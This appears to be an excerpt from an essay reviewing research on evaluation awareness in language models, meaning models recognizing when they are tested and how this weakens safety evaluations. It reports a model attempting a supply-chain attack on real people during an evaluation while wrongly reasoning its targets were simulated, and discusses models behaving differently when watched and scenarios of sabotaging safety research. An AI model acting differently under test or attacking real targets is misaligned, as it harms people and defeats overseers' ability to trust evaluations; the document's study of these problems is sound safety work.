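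cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

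Studies disagree about how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that raised or lowered this awareness. Some changed behavior on safety tasks, in directions that differed between models, while another found at most a small effect on answers. Researchers cannot settle the question by reading what models write. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six open-weight models, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness.

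An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

A model can also make the opposite mistake, treating real targets as simulated. During AISI's hacking evaluation in July 2026, when agents acted against real people, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

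Nobody had altered an input to cause this. The actions were competent and targeted real people, and each step would have been hard to label correctly. It isn't clear that more adversarial examples would have prevented it, though searching a broader range of situations might have revealed it sooner.

### What carries over

Of the tools developed for input attacks, those that search for failures are the most useful for studying goals and agency. Varying the training environment corrected the CoinRun agents' goal. Developers can attack a reward model, have people label the responses it overrates, and train it again. They can also put a strict filter between a model and its users. These tools work on both agents and classifiers, as long as someone can recognize a bad outcome and create the situation that leads to it.

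Test recognition is a bigger problem for methods that infer safety from a clean test record, because they assume that behavior in tests is representative of behavior in use. A model with fixed parameters responds the same way to identical inputs, so real use is just another part of the input space, and someone who sees the problem as continuous with robustness research can call test recognition a kind of distribution shift. This kind is unusually hard to deal with because every test may share the clue that changes the behavior, and running more tests with the same clue does not help.

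Replaying real conversations would remove the clue that a common request is a test. But there are few or no recorded cases of an AI system with a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so testers have to invent them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and could sabotage safety research. The four models they tested could not reliably tell these scenarios from real use, though newer models may be able to.

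Another approach is to alter the model's internal activity so that it no longer detects that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which this made a model behave during a test as it did with real users. However, the researchers had trained that model to behave differently in tests, so they knew what to look for. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

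Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behavior in a test that the model recognized deserves much less weight.
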